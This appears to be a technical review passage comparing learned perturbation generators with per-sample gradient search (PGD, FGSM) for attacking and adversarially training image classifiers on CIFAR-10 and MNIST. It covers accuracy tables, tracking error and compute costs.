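Dong and colleagues compared generators with per-sample search on five frozen CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255, retraining the generators for each classifier. One generator outputs the mean and spread of a distribution from which the attacker draws a perturbation. The other takes random noise along with the image and outputs the perturbation directly. The comparison also includes an attack that optimises the same kind of distribution as the first generator, but separately for each image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

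| Classifier | PGD, 20 steps | Distribution optimised per image | Distribution generator | Noise-input generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.24% | 9.83% |
| Trained on PGD examples | 50.03% | 49.97% | 50.46% | 50.36% |
| Trained on per-image distributions | 52.18% | 51.96% | 52.71% | 52.82% |
| Trained with the distribution generator | 51.95% | 51.62% | 52.85% | 52.72% |
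| Trained with the noise-input generator | 52.28% | 51.46% | 52.76% | 52.48% |

PGD beat both generators on every classifier, by more than nine percentage points on the undefended one and by 0.20 to 0.90 points on the four defended ones. The per-image distribution attack serves as a control because it draws perturbations from the same family as the distribution generator. It reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, so the 9.24% accuracy that remained under the distribution generator comes from predicting the distribution with a shared network. The control also computed 200 gradients per image (20 steps with 10 gradient samples each), compared with PGD's 20.

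Amortisation does not always leave a gap that large. AdvGAN succeeded on 99.3% of images against a different undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with the same cap. Dong and colleagues suspect that limited generator capacity makes it hard to find good perturbations for every input, although they offer this to explain their training results. The distribution generator has about 13 million weights, based on its published layer sizes. Its 9.24% could also include tracking error from incomplete training, or generalisation error on the test images. Comparing generators of several sizes on both training and test images would help to separate these causes.

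The generators in the table also received more information than an ATN or AdvGAN generator. Their input was the image plus two gradients of the classifier's loss, one at the unaltered image and one at its FGSM version. Dong and colleagues added the gradients because earlier work had found that generators did poorly with the image alone. The figures therefore describe a partly amortised attack that still needs two gradients for each new image, and the gap would probably be wider without the gradients.

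Accuracy is also a coarse measure of the gap, which is defined in terms of loss. An attack on an image counts as successful once the classifier mislabels it, however high the loss. On an undefended classifier, PGD can keep raising the loss long after the label has changed, so two attacks that reduce accuracy equally may differ greatly in average loss.

### Why robust classifiers may narrow the gap

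The gap narrows partly because a robust classifier has fewer images left to break. But the generator also missed a smaller share of the images that search could break. The undefended classifier labelled 94.81% of unaltered images correctly. PGD broke all of these, and the distribution generator missed 9.7% of them. On the PGD-trained classifier, search lowered accuracy by 36.88 points, from 86.91% to 50.03%, and the generator fell short of that drop by 0.43 points, or 1.2%.

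The choice of search explains much of the remaining difference. On the undefended classifier, PGD with 20 steps already lowers accuracy to zero, so no attack could be stronger. On the PGD-trained classifier, 100 steps lowered accuracy to 49.40%, and counting an image as robust only if it survived all six of Dong and colleagues' white-box attacks lowered it to 48.26%. Against that last figure, the generator missed 5.7% of the breakable images. A stronger search could raise this share further.

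Smoothness may explain some of what is left, though this is an inference, not a measured cause. If the loss is nearly linear across the allowed set, FGSM is nearly optimal, and a generator that receives the gradient has little to learn beyond taking its sign. The table gives this explanation only mixed support. Dong and colleagues found smoother loss surfaces on the three classifiers trained with distributions than on the PGD-trained one, yet the generators trailed PGD by 0.20 to 0.90 points on those three and by 0.33 to 0.43 on the PGD-trained one.

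PGD's estimate of robust accuracy is usually close to AutoAttack's. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) puts the difference on ImageNet at typically less than 1%. But in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with a one-step method had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. A generator that matched PGD on that classifier would still leave its accuracy almost nine points higher than AutoAttack does.

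### Where a generator can beat search

R(θ) limits both kinds of attack, but the proof doesn't establish that either is stronger. In the worked example, PGD can do worse than a generator. If x = 0.05 and PGD starts from a random perturbation of −0.08, the perturbed input is −0.03. The gradient there is negative, so PGD moves to δ = −0.1, where the loss is 0.05. The best perturbation is positive and gives a loss of 0.15. At this x, a quarter of random starts send PGD in the wrong direction.

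Averaged over all inputs, PGD with small steps and one random start falls short of the best attack by about 0.0017, while a clipped generator with a slope of 5 falls short by only 0.001. Running PGD from two random starts and keeping the better result cuts its shortfall to about 0.0004, less than the generator's. FGSM from the unaltered input finds the best attack in this example, but only because the gradient there always points to the higher peak.

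The generator has an advantage because it shares weights across inputs. Training on x = 0.5 teaches it to push positive numbers upwards, and it applies the same rule at 0.05, where a search with an unlucky start goes wrong. Amos suggests that amortised optimisers may do well for this reason on problems where gradient search does poorly. Elsewhere he cautions that they usually cannot match the accuracy of standard solvers, and that most of their successes are on problems those solvers can already handle one at a time.

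There is little evidence that image generators do this. AdvGAN's lead over PGD on MNIST mostly disappears against a search with restarts. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, trained a classifier to withstand gradient-based attacks and found it less robust against attacks from a neural network. This suggests that a generator can find weaknesses that remain after training against gradient attacks. However, the gradient attacks used in training were one-step, so the result does not show that a generator would beat a long search.

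A per-sample search can also use information from other inputs without a generator. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that different random starting points can produce nearly identical classifier outputs, so extra runs can find much the same perturbation. One remedy is to push the classifier's outputs in a random direction for the first few steps. Another attack, A³, chooses that direction using perturbations that have already caused misclassifications.

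Sharing an adversary across inputs is also risky, because a bad solution affects every input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a paper on analysing a model's weights, uses a single adversary that persists across training batches and takes three optimisation steps on each. This requires little compute, but the model in training might trap the adversary in a local extremum and make the adversary's loss useless. The paper therefore evaluates with a new adversary for every batch and more optimisation steps.

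### Combining a generator with search

An attacker can combine the generator with per-sample search. One forward pass through the classifier shows whether the generator's output has worked, and the attacker can then run a search only on the images where it has failed. Amos recommends this fallback wherever checking a solution takes little computation. On the undefended classifier in the table, running 20-step PGD on the remaining 9.24% of images would take 1.8 gradients per image, averaged over all images. Adding the two gradients the generator uses brings the total to 3.8, compared with 20 for running PGD on every image. On the PGD-trained classifier the total is 12.1, because the generator fails on about half the images and PGD also fails on most of those.

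The saving is smaller if PGD also stops as soon as an image is misclassified. Adversarial training would also benefit less, because its attack is meant to find the highest loss on each image, and misclassification does not show that it has.

A search can also start from the generator's output. In the worked example, one signed gradient step of size 0.1 from the clipped generator's output, followed by clipping, reaches the best perturbation for every input except zero. The output is already on the correct side, and the gradient step adds the missing distance. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) gives the same remedy for an encoder's amortisation gap, using the network's output as initial values and then refining them for each data point. *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* adds an amortised step to a gradient attack to speed it up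 against defences that hide their gradients.

A perturbation with a lower loss can be a better starting point than the most damaging one a generator can output, because it may lie on the slope of a higher peak. Amos therefore distinguishes warm-starting, which trains the generator without regard to the search that follows, from training through the search, which rewards the final result. Training through ordinary gradient steps requires second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation. PGD's signed steps avoid this computation because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can pass the gradient at the end of the search straight back to the generator, except at pixels that clipping has fixed at the cap, which contribute no gradient.

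*Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) trains a classifier with the help of a generator, which takes an image and the sign of its loss gradient and outputs the starting point for one FGSM step. Two-step PGD uses the same number of gradients per image, but its first gradient alone determines where the second step begins. Classifiers trained with the learned start scored about 3% higher under AutoAttack than those trained with two-step PGD. This comparison measures the trained classifiers, not the strength of the attack, and leaves out the compute needed to train and run the generator. Robustness was highest when the generator took both the image and the gradient as input.

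## Generators that read the defender's gradients

An image-only generator such as AdvGAN's receives nothing from the classifier at the moment of attack, so whatever it exploits has to be in its weights φ already. PGD has no learned weights and computes a new gradient at every step. These are the two ends of a range, because an attacker can also give a trained network some fresh information about the classifier:

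$$\delta = g_\phi\big(x,\; I_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

Here I_θ(x, y) is whatever the attacker computes from the classifier's current weights θ. It may be nothing, one gradient, several gradients, or a PGD search whose settings a network chooses.

Access to the current gradient matters most while the classifier is in training. When the classifier's parameters θ change, the gradient changes too, so a generator that receives it produces a different perturbation even if its own parameters φ stay the same. An image-only generator can't respond until φ is updated. FGSM is the extreme case, since its rule, "output ε times the sign of the gradient", applies unchanged to any classifier. A generator that receives the gradient can learn something close to this rule, so with enough capacity the best one should do about as well as FGSM or better. It can also use the image to correct FGSM where the loss is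 far from linear.

The gradient of the loss also depends on the correct label, which an image-only generator has to infer.

Lee, Han and Lee trained a classifier against a generator that received the classifier's gradients as input in *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (2017). Jiang, Chen and colleagues directly compared different generator inputs in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (2020; first version 2018).

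### Three attackers with different inputs

Jiang and colleagues train a convolutional network as the attacker, together with the classifier. A scaled tanh keeps its output within the budget. Their naive attacker receives only the image:

$$\delta = g_\phi(x)$$

The gradient attacker receives the image and the gradient of the loss at that image, joined into one input:

$$\delta = g_\phi\big([\,x,\; \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\,]\big)$$

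The two-step attacker applies the same network twice. Its first output δ⁰ is the gradient attacker's perturbation. It then computes a new gradient at the perturbed image, feeds both back into the network, and adds the result to δ⁰:

$$\delta = \Pi\Big(\delta^0 + g_\phi\big([\,x+\delta^0,\; \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^0), y)\,]\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π maps the sum back into the allowed set. Jiang and colleagues stop at two steps because training φ requires backpropagating through every application of the network, which takes a lot of computation for long sequences.

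With the gradient attacker, one training step on a batch B goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered images and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Run the attacker on the images and gradients to obtain the perturbations.
3. Run the classifier on the perturbed images and compute the loss.
4. Update both networks on that loss, in opposite directions.

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_1 \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha_2 \nabla_\phi \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

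The attacker is never trained to convergence against one version of the classifier. Both networks start from scratch and change together for 100 epochs.

### Accuracy and speed

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031, slightly under 8/255. "Own attacker" means the attacker that was trained alongside that classifier.

| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Own attacker | Seconds per epoch |
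|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – | 1,311 |
| Naive attacker | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – | 294 |
| Gradient attacker | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 49.68% | 618 |
| Two-step attacker | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 52.71% | 805 |

Training against the naive attacker gave no protection from PGD. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was about that of an undefended network, so the training seems to have changed it very little. It was also weak against transferred attacks. In a test with smaller attacker networks, its accuracy was 25.95% under ten-step PGD perturbations computed on a separate, undefended network, compared with 86.87% for the classifier trained with the gradient attacker.

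The two attackers that read gradients were strong against their own classifiers. The gradient attacker, which used one gradient per image, lowered accuracy more than 20-step PGD did. It came within 1.96 percentage points of 100-step PGD, and the two-step attacker came within 0.59 points. However, 20-step PGD beat both generators on all five frozen classifiers that Dong and colleagues tested.

A weak PGD search may account for part of this difference. Jiang and colleagues started PGD almost exactly at the unaltered image and moved each pixel by about a tenth of the budget per step. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of the classifier trained with the gradient attacker by another 3.45 points, but lowered that of Dong and colleagues' PGD-trained classifier by only 0.63 points. Twenty steps were evidently too few to test the classifier trained with the gradient attacker, so 20-step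 PGD is a weak baseline for it.

Training with the gradient attacker was 2.1 times as fast as PGD training, and training with the two-step attacker was 1.6 times as fast. Ten-step PGD training needs eleven passes through the classifier per image, ten for the attack and one for the update, while the gradient attacker needs only two, so counting passes alone would predict a larger speedup. An epoch without any attack took 107 seconds, so two passes would take about 213 of the 618 seconds in an epoch with the gradient attacker. Most of the remaining time presumably goes into running and training the attacker.

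A smaller attacker, which shrinks the image internally and enlarges it again, cut the time per epoch from about 620 to 480 seconds but made training less stable. The classifier trained with the smaller gradient attacker scored 53.02% under 20-step PGD, better than the one trained with the full-sized attacker. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient search with a different loss function, it scored 42.72%, against 53.5% with the full-sized attacker. This reversal is a reason for caution about the figures in the table.

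### A reproduction that failed

Dong and colleagues had no source code for the method and could not reproduce the reported results with the configuration that Jiang and colleagues describe. They then trained with their own configuration, using the classifier and generator designs from their other experiments. The resulting classifier scored 88.15% on unaltered images, 48.55% under 20-step PGD and 47.14% under 100-step PGD.

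Under that configuration, ordinary PGD training did better, with 50.03% and 49.40%. This reversed the ranking Jiang and colleagues had found, although the PGD-trained classifier was 1.24 points less accurate on unaltered images. The classifier trained with the generator scored 65.50% under FGSM, 18 points more than under 100-step PGD. The difference was 11 points for a classifier trained with Dong and colleagues' distribution generator. The simpler generator may have prepared its classifier better for one-step perturbations than for those found by a long search.

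This second experiment doesn't prove the original figures wrong. Dong and colleagues gave their generator two gradients instead of one, used a lower learning rate, and trained for 76 epochs instead of 100. They were also presenting a competing method. But an independent group could not reproduce the original claim from the published description, so the claim needs other support, and the original comparison on CIFAR-10 offers little.

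The main problem with Jiang and colleagues' result is the baseline. They did not train their own PGD classifier on CIFAR-10, but took 47.04% from Mądry and colleagues, whose paper gives 45.8% for a 20-step attack. In *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later used PGD training with early stopping on the same architecture and measured 55.08% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 54.32% for the two-step attacker's classifier. The test settings differ slightly, but the two-step attacker's 7-point lead disappears against this stronger PGD baseline.

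The CIFAR-100 comparison is fairer because Jiang and colleagues trained the baseline themselves, for the same number of epochs. Under 100-step PGD, the PGD-trained classifier scored 22.06%, the one trained against the gradient attacker 26.69%, and the one trained against the two-step attacker 29.75%. Under 20-step PGD, the classifier trained against the two-step attacker scored 31.03% and the PGD-trained one 23.75%. However, Jia and colleagues report 31.69% under 20 steps for early-stopped PGD training on CIFAR-100. The learned attackers may have made training less sensitive to when it stops, but nobody has shown that they beat a well-tuned search.

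Jiang and colleagues also combined the gradient attacker with adversarial interpolation training, which chooses perturbations by comparing an image's internal features with those of another image, and alters the label. They report 79.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD, which looks too good, since RobustBench's leading network scores 73.71% under AutoAttack. It is far more likely that PGD missed weaknesses in the 2020 classifier than that this classifier was more robust than RobustBench's leader. Jiang and colleagues checked for the usual signs of misleading gradients and found none, but the check cannot rule such gradients out.

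Later work suggests that a related generator also has no advantage over PGD. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) used the published code and recommended settings to test L2LDA, a convolutional generator that builds its perturbation over several steps. On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy of L2LDA-trained classifiers under any attack tested was 34.27% with one architecture and 44.19% with another, compared with 40.75% and 45.13% for PGD training. L2LDA training also took 1,972 seconds per epoch, compared with 122 for PGD training.

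The contrast between the naive and gradient attackers is much harder to dismiss, because both come from the same experiment and the difference between 0.01% and 51.17% is too large to result from tuning. Dong and colleagues relied on this finding to design their own generators but did not retest it. Independent evidence also supports the gain in speed. Training with Dong and colleagues' generators was nearly twice as fast as training with seven-step PGD, which takes less compute than the ten-step version. L2LDA's running time shows that the gain depends on using few steps and a generator that needs little compute.

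### A learned rule for every step

Xiong and Hsieh keep PGD's ten steps and learn what to do with the gradient at each one. They had found that PGD's fixed step size wastes some of its gradients. On a PGD-trained MNIST classifier, choosing the size of every step by a line search, which tries smaller and smaller steps until one raises the loss enough, lowered accuracy from 87.33% to 86.09%. Line searches take too much computation for regular use in training, so Xiong and Hsieh train a small recurrent network to choose the steps:

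$$(\delta_t, h_{t+1}) = m_\phi(g_t, h_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi(x_t + \delta_t)$$

The network m_φ receives the current gradient g_t and a memory h_t of earlier gradients, and outputs the next change to the image. Π here returns the image to the allowed neighbourhood of the original. Each pixel value has its own memory of ten numbers, but all pixel values share the same weights. There are 10 weights from the gradient to the memory, 100 within the memory and 10 from the memory to the output, so φ has 120 parameters, compared with 500,944 for L2LDA.

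A network this small can only learn how to turn a sequence of gradients into a sequence of steps, since it cannot store what a cat looks like or where a particular classifier is weak. Xiong and Hsieh removed the network's usual constant terms because a constant would keep changing the image even after the gradient had fallen to zero at a peak.

They train φ to raise the loss after every step, with later steps counting more:

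$$\max_\phi \; \sum_{t=1}^{10} t \cdot L(f_\theta(x_t), y)$$

Rewarding the early steps as well makes the search converge faster. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 42.32% after ten steps of PGD, 41.07% after ten learned steps, and 40.75% after 100 steps of PGD. Ten learned steps gave about four fifths of the further drop in accuracy that came from extending PGD from ten steps to 100. The learned rule was trained only on ten-step searches, but running it for 40 steps lowered accuracy to 40.70%, slightly below 100-step PGD.

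Classifiers trained against the learned optimiser were slightly more robust than PGD-trained ones. Measured by the lowest accuracy under any attack tested, the gain was 2.14 points for one CIFAR-10 architecture, 0.85 for a larger one and 1.23 on MNIST. Xiong and Hsieh ran every method five times and reported the worst run, but they did not use AutoAttack, and a different attack could reverse a gain as small as one point.

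This form of learning slows adversarial training. An epoch took 268.5 seconds, 2.2 times as long as with PGD, because the attack still computes ten gradients and the trainer must also update φ through the sequence of steps. The extra computation improves the search, but PGD could use the same time to take more steps. Xiong and Hsieh compare their method only with ten-step PGD training, so their results don't show whether roughly twenty steps of PGD, which would take a similar time, would have given the same improvement.

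### A graph network shaped like the classifier

A gradient at the pixels summarises the classifier's response in one number per pixel value. A white-box attacker could use far more, including every weight and the state of every neuron. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks*, Jaeckle and Kumar built AdvGNN, an attacker that uses this extra information. A graph neural network passes information between points along the links that join them. AdvGNN's graph has one point for each neuron in the classifier and one link for each connection, labelled with that connection's weight.

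At every step of an attack, AdvGNN works as follows:

1. It collects three kinds of information at each neuron: the gradient at the current image, lower and upper bounds on the values the neuron can take within the allowed set, and the solution of a simplified version of the attack problem.
2. A small learned network turns this information into a list of 32 numbers for each neuron.
3. A forward and a backward pass through the graph update these lists, so that each one reflects the whole classifier.
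4. A learned output layer converts the lists at the input pixels into a direction, and the attacker moves the image that way and projects it back into the budget.

AdvGNN's learned weights depend on the type of neuron and layer, not on the number of neurons, so the same weights can be used to attack a classifier of another size. Jaeckle and Kumar prove that, with suitable weights, AdvGNN reproduces FGSM or PGD exactly. They trained it over 40 steps, counting early progress more than late progress.

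Jaeckle and Kumar gave each image its own perturbation budget, chosen so that adversarial examples existed but were rare, and let each attack run for up to 100 seconds. The three classifiers, Base, Wide and Deep, had all undergone PGD training. They trained AdvGNN on Base and tuned it for 15 minutes on Deep, which has more layers, but did not train it on Wide, which has more neurons per layer. The table gives the mean time per image, with the share of images on which the attack timed out in brackets.

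| Classifier | PGD | FGSM steps with momentum | AdvGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 87.4 s (83.0%) | 40.4 s (27.1%) | 13.5 s (9.4%) |
| Wide | 80.4 s (75.4%) | 31.1 s (20.5%) | 24.1 s (18.5%) |
| Deep | 84.3 s (80.5%) | 60.6 s (47.9%) | 51.7 s (43.2%) |

PGD probably did worse here than it would on an ordinary test, because Jaeckle and Kumar set the budgets by running a long PGD search with many restarts and finding the smallest budget at which it still succeeded. This selects cases at the limit of what PGD can do, but some of them may be easy for another kind of attack. The momentum attack, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, is the better comparison. AdvGNN took 67% less time than the momentum attack on Base, 23% less on Wide and 15% less on Deep. Much of what AdvGNN learned therefore seems to have been specific to the classifier it was trained on.

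A classifier also changes during adversarial training, but its architecture stays fixed and its weights change gradually, so this is an easier case than the move from Base to Deep. Jaeckle and Kumar leave adversarial training to future work, so it is unknown whether AdvGNN could keep up. It would have to compute neuron bounds and solve the simplified problem for each new version of the classifier, and both steps add computation to every attack.

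### Networks that choose PGD's settings

A network can also choose only the settings for PGD, which then computes the perturbation. In LAS-AT, the method of Jia and colleagues, a strategy network takes an image and selects a budget between 3/255 and 15/255, a step size between 1/255 and 6/255, and a number of steps between 3 and 15. PGD then attacks the current classifier with those settings. Because the number of steps is discrete, no gradient can flow back through it. Jia and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that samples a choice and makes it more likely in future if the outcome was good.

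A strategy network that only maximised the loss could choose the largest budget every time, so the objective has two more terms. The trainer makes a trial update to the classifier using the perturbed image, then measures how well the updated classifier withstands a standard PGD attack and how well it labels the unaltered image. Strategies that improve either result score higher, so the strategy network is rewarded for helping the classifier learn as well as for raising its loss. During training, the strategy network moved from a wide mix of budgets to mostly large ones.

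On CIFAR-10, LAS-AT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.69% with PGD training to 53.58%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 85.17% to 86.23%. It also added 1.62 points to AWP, a stronger form of adversarial training that perturbs the classifier's weights as well as the images. Part of the gain came from the two terms added to the adversarial loss. On a smaller classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.06% with the adversarial loss alone and 49.89% with all three terms.

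Unlike those of Jiang and colleagues, these comparisons used both a reliable attack and a well-trained baseline. However, ordinary PGD training used a fixed budget of 8/255, the same as in the test, while LAS-AT often trained at larger budgets. Some of its benefit may therefore come from the larger budgets rather than from choosing them for each image. Training the smaller classifier took 365 minutes with LAS-AT and 261 with PGD. LAS-AT took 1,378 minutes when both networks were updated equally often.

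In *A2*, by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, the attacker uses the current gradient at every step to pick one of seven operations, including an FGSM step, a step with momentum, random noise and no change. It also sets the step size. For ten steps there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, sequences of operations. PGD is one of them, so the best attacker in this space cannot be weaker than PGD with the same step size and number of steps. A smooth approximation to the random choice allows φ to be trained with ordinary gradients instead of REINFORCE.

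Xu and colleagues tested A2 on four frozen, robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. With 20 steps and the wider range of step sizes, it lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.15 points more than 100-step PGD, and by 0.17 to 0.52 points more than 20-step PGD. The improvement was larger with ten steps, up to 1.13 points, because well-chosen steps matter more in a short search. Choosing the operations took little time. A 20-step attack on one of the larger networks took 303 seconds with A2 and 288 with PGD.

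Xu and colleagues describe 20-step A2 as a better attack than 100-step PGD with a fifth of the computation, but that figure leaves out training. A2 needed 10 to 20 epochs to become reliable. If those epochs used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 20 epochs of 20 steps would take 20 million gradients. Each later attack saves 80 gradients compared with 100-step PGD, so A2 would have to attack 250,000 images to save as many gradients as its training used. In adversarial training, the same steps update φ and train the classifier, so A2 needs no separate training phase.

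### Where a generator becomes a search

A generator, in the sense that fits AdvGAN, outputs the perturbation itself. LAS-AT's strategy network outputs only three settings for PGD, which then computes the perturbation, and A2 chooses among operations that other people designed. These two attacks are more accurately called searches with learned settings. Both can be written as one function, with shared weights φ, of the image and the classifier, but so can PGD with a hand-picked step size, which nobody would call a generator. Xiong and Hsieh's optimiser and AdvGNN are closer to being generators because their networks produce the steps, though they need fresh information from the classifier for each one.

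The table arranges the attackers by how they divide the work. Its last column gives each attacker's time relative to PGD in the same experiment. Except for A2, this is the time for an epoch or a full run of adversarial training.

| Attacker | Computed from the current classifier | Output of the learned network | Time relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | The perturbation | 0.22 |
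| Gradient | One gradient | The perturbation | 0.47 |
| Two-step | Two gradients | Two successive changes | 0.61 |
| Learned optimiser | Ten gradients | Ten successive changes | 2.2 |
| AdvGNN | Weights, neuron bounds and a gradient at every step | The direction of each step | Not tested in training |
| A2 | A gradient at every step | The kind and size of each step | 1.05 to 1.07, attack only |
| LAS-AT | 3 to 15 gradients | Budget, step size and number of steps | 1.4 |

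The naive attacker and LAS-AT's strategy network both take a single unaltered image as input, yet training with the naive attacker gave no robustness, while training with the strategy network beat PGD training. The difference comes from the gradients that PGD computes after the strategy network outputs its settings. If the strategy network falls behind the classifier, the PGD attack is badly tuned, but even in the worst case it takes three small steps using gradients from the classifier's current weights. If the naive attacker falls behind, its perturbations may no longer do any harm.

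Only the naive, gradient and two-step attackers made training faster than it is with PGD, and the naive attacker's speed was useless. Any savings from amortisation therefore depend on attackers that use one or two gradients, including those of Dong and colleagues. The gains of LAS-AT and A2 suggest that tuning a search can improve it, but they are weak evidence of how much of the search a network could replace.

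## Following a defender whose weights change

Let θₜ and φₜ be the weights of the classifier and the generator after t training steps. The tracking error eₜ is how much lower the classifier's loss is on the perturbations from φₜ than on those from the best generator weights for θₜ. A generator tracks the classifier if eₜ stays small at every step. A small error at the end is not enough, because each classifier update uses the perturbations the generator can produce at that step. If the generator lags for the middle third of training, the classifier trains on weak adversarial examples for that third. Keeping up is also easiest at the end, because training schedules usually cut the classifier's learning rate in the later epochs, and its weights then barely move.

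Tracking error depends on how far each classifier update moves the best φ, how many updates the generator gets in between, and what the generator reads. A simple model shows how the first two interact. Suppose that every classifier update adds at most d to the tracking error and every generator update removes a share ρ of what is there. With k generator updates after each classifier update, the error settles at no more than

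$$e = \frac{(1-\rho)^k}{1-(1-\rho)^k}\; d$$

If ρ is a tenth, one generator update per classifier update leaves an error of up to 9d, five leave 1.4d, and 25 leave 0.08d. Lowering the classifier's learning rate reduces d, and giving the generator the classifier's current gradient can reduce it too. The model can underestimate the error, because a real generator can get stuck at a local peak where further updates remove none of it.

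### A linear example

Suppose a classifier with weights w labels a two-entry input x correctly whenever the margin w·x is positive, and an attacker can change each entry by at most 0.1. When w = (2, −1), the best perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.3. This perturbation is best for every x, so a generator that always outputs it has no amortisation gap, and any later shortfall is tracking error. The table shows what happens if the generator stays fixed while the weights change.

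| Classifier weights | Effect of the old perturbation | Best perturbation | Its effect | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | −0.3 | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.3 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | −0.1 | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| (1, 2) | +0.1 | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 | 0.4 |

When the weights are (1, 2), the old perturbation raises the margin, so it helps the classifier. Each weight wᵢ that changes sign leaves the margin 0.2|wᵢ| higher than the best perturbation would. Even a large move from (2, −1) to (20, −10) would cause no error, because neither weight changes sign. FGSM's rule, "output 0.1 times the sign of the loss gradient", stays exact throughout because this classifier is linear.

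Training against the old perturbation pushes the classifier towards weights where that perturbation fails. To raise the margin on x + δ, the trainer moves w in the direction of x + δ, so every update includes a small push along (−0.1, 0.1). At first this push shrinks both weights towards zero. Once the second weight becomes positive, an up-to-date attacker would reverse the push on it, but a stale generator keeps pushing it upwards.

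A generator that closely fitted an earlier version of the classifier can be the slowest to adapt, because training barely changes a tanh output that is near its limit.

### Joint training with an image-only generator

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained a classifier and an image-only generator together on a single objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi F(\theta,\phi), \qquad F(\theta,\phi) = \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i + \epsilon\, G_\phi(x_i)), y_i)$$

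The first sum is the loss on unaltered images, and the second is the loss on perturbed ones. Wang and Yu weighted them equally, with λ = 1. A final tanh layer keeps the perturbations within the budget. Both networks start from random weights.

When Wang and Yu updated both networks at the same time, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training could settle where no small change to φ seemed to raise the loss, although more gradient steps on φ would have produced a stronger attack. They therefore gave the generator five gradient steps for every classifier update, all on the mini-batch that the classifier was about to train on. On MNIST they repeated this five times, for a total of 25 steps. Using the same mini-batch lets the generator fit the images used in the next update, though some of what it learns may not carry over to other images. In that respect the procedure resembles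 a per-sample search with shared weights.

They also added a penalty to the classifier's objective:

$$F(\theta,\phi) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta,\phi)\|^2$$

If a classifier update leaves the generator with a steep gradient, the generator can easily raise the loss again, and training zigzags. The penalty discourages such updates. It is zero wherever the generator's gradient is zero, so it leaves the possible end points of training unchanged. To first order, it also has the same effect as training the classifier against a slightly later generator:

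$$\nabla_\theta F + \gamma\, \nabla^2_{\theta\phi}F\; \nabla_\phi F \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta F(\theta,\; \phi + \gamma \nabla_\phi F)$$

On MNIST, γ and the generator's learning rate were both 0.01, so, ignoring momentum, the classifier trained against roughly the generator as it would be one step later. But the penalty does not detect every lag. In the linear example, a generator stuck at 99% of the cap has almost no gradient even when its tracking error is 0.4.

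### White-box and black-box results

Wang and Yu tested the classifiers with ten-step PGD. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the classifier trained with the generator had 87.09% accuracy, and the one trained with PGD had 92.92%. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/256, they also report accuracy against adversarial examples made by running PGD on an independently trained copy of the classifier.

| Training | Unaltered images | White-box PGD | PGD on an undefended copy | PGD on a PGD-trained copy | PGD on a generator-trained copy |
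|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.59% | 1.32% | 22.88% | 75.06% | 55.34% |
| PGD | 75.30% | 41.16% | 74.23% | 55.72% | 73.09% |
| Generator | 91.08% | 44.28% | 79.48% | 74.04% | 66.74% |

In Wang and Yu's figures, the small classifier trained with PGD is three points less accurate against PGD than the one trained with the generator, although they write that the PGD-trained classifier does best. A wider network reverses the order, with 60.15% accuracy after PGD training and 49.55% after training with the generator. The small generator-trained classifier's 44.28% against PGD also overstates its resistance to search, because its accuracy fell 28.5 points from 72.81% under FGSM, which takes one step where PGD takes ten. The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy fell only 6.5 points.

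Wang and Yu claim robustness mainly against black-box attacks, and they base the claim on how the generator works. It uses the same parameters φ for every image and has no access to the classifier's weights θ when it produces a perturbation, which they consider closer to the position of an attacker who lacks the weights. The analogy is loose, because φ is trained with gradients that pass through θ, and their black-box tests use perturbations found by searching separately for each image on copies of the classifier.

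Much of the classifier's lead in those tests comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered images. PGD examples from an undefended copy lower its accuracy by 11.6 points, and the PGD-trained classifier's by only 1.1. Its worst black-box result in the table, 66.74%, is still higher than the PGD-trained classifier's 55.72%. With the wider network, the PGD-trained classifier does better, at 68.82% to 62.71%, so the advantage depends on which network is used.

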